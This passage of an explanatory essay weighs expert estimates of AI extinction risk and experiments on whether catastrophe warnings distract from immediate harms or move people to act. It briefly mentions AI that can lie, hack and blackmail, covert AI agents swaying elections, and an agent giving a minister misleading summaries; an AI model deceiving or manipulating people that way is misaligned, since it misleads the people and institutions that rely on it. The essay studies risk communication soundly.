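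In the World Economic Forum podcast, Bengio called even a 10 per cent probability of catastrophe intolerable and attributed that estimate to many researchers, according to *AI can lie, hack and blackmail*, a summary from the Mexican university UDLAP. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving gave a higher figure, 50 per cent, in Time in October 2026, and SmarterArticles reports that a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. These figures and Bengio's own 2023 estimate of 20 per cent aren't directly comparable, because they cover different outcomes and periods.

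Estimates of the chance of human extinction are judgments that can't be tested against a record of outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can check her accuracy by counting how often it rained. Extinction would happen only once and leave no one to check. A survey's median is steadier than one person's guess, since a single extreme answer barely moves it. But researchers read the same papers and talk to each other, so thousands of them can make the same mistake.

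Researchers could make forecasts about democracy easier to check by making them more specific. For instance, they could ask experts how likely it is that a court will annul a national election before 2030 because of covert AI agents, then score the answers in 2030. With enough such questions, they would learn which experts' probabilities deserve some trust.

### The distraction objection

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes the editorial and asks in reply why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

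The objection is right only if talk of extinction makes politicians focus on future dangers and that focus comes at the expense of present ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines each step and finds the argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate harms has held up or grown alongside discussion of extinction. But this trend can't rule out the possibility that attention to present harms would have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

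In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings of catastrophe make individuals less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe to begin with.

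Hoes summed up the immediate threats as "bias, misinformation, job loss" and contrasted them with "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to that phrase but points out that any bias she had was against the people her result supports. In the University of Zurich press release, she concluded only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

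That caution is justified, because reading a few headlines is a much weaker experience than months of alarming news. Participants could also say they were very concerned about every risk on the list, but a parliament has limited sitting days and a research funder has a fixed budget. Extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if citizens stayed just as worried about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

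### Which warning moves people?

People can believe a warning about extinction and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not produced lasting public action. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. According to the paper, concern rises when messages focus on nearer harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, and a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this.

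The result fits the truck driver's priorities and the sudden opposition to data centres, but it needs independent confirmation. Several of the researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and the sample was small for comparing messages. If each person had read one of two messages, the test could have reliably detected only differences of at least about 9 percentage points in a yes-or-no answer. The result doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, who tested whether one worry displaces another, not which worry leads people to act.

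In his remarks to AFP, which did not exactly follow either approach, Bengio presented extinction as the extreme end of a range that also included a banking shutdown. Hoes and Gilardi's result suggests that mentioning extinction probably does little to reduce concern about the lesser outcomes, and Trippenbach and colleagues' result suggests that the lesser outcomes may worry people who are unmoved by extinction. But neither experiment tested a message that combined them in this way. A week without bank payments might seem trivial next to the death of everyone, or the smaller example might make the speaker sound more reasonable and lead listeners to take the larger one more seriously.

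It is also uncertain whether people see damage to democracy as a nearer harm than extinction. A minister relying on an agent's misleading summaries may seem almost as remote to them as extinction, unlike losing their own job. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read about extinction alone, democratic harm alone, or a range of harms ending with extinction, then comparing their support for a specific law. They would need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point difference, and a second survey some months later to see whether it lasted.
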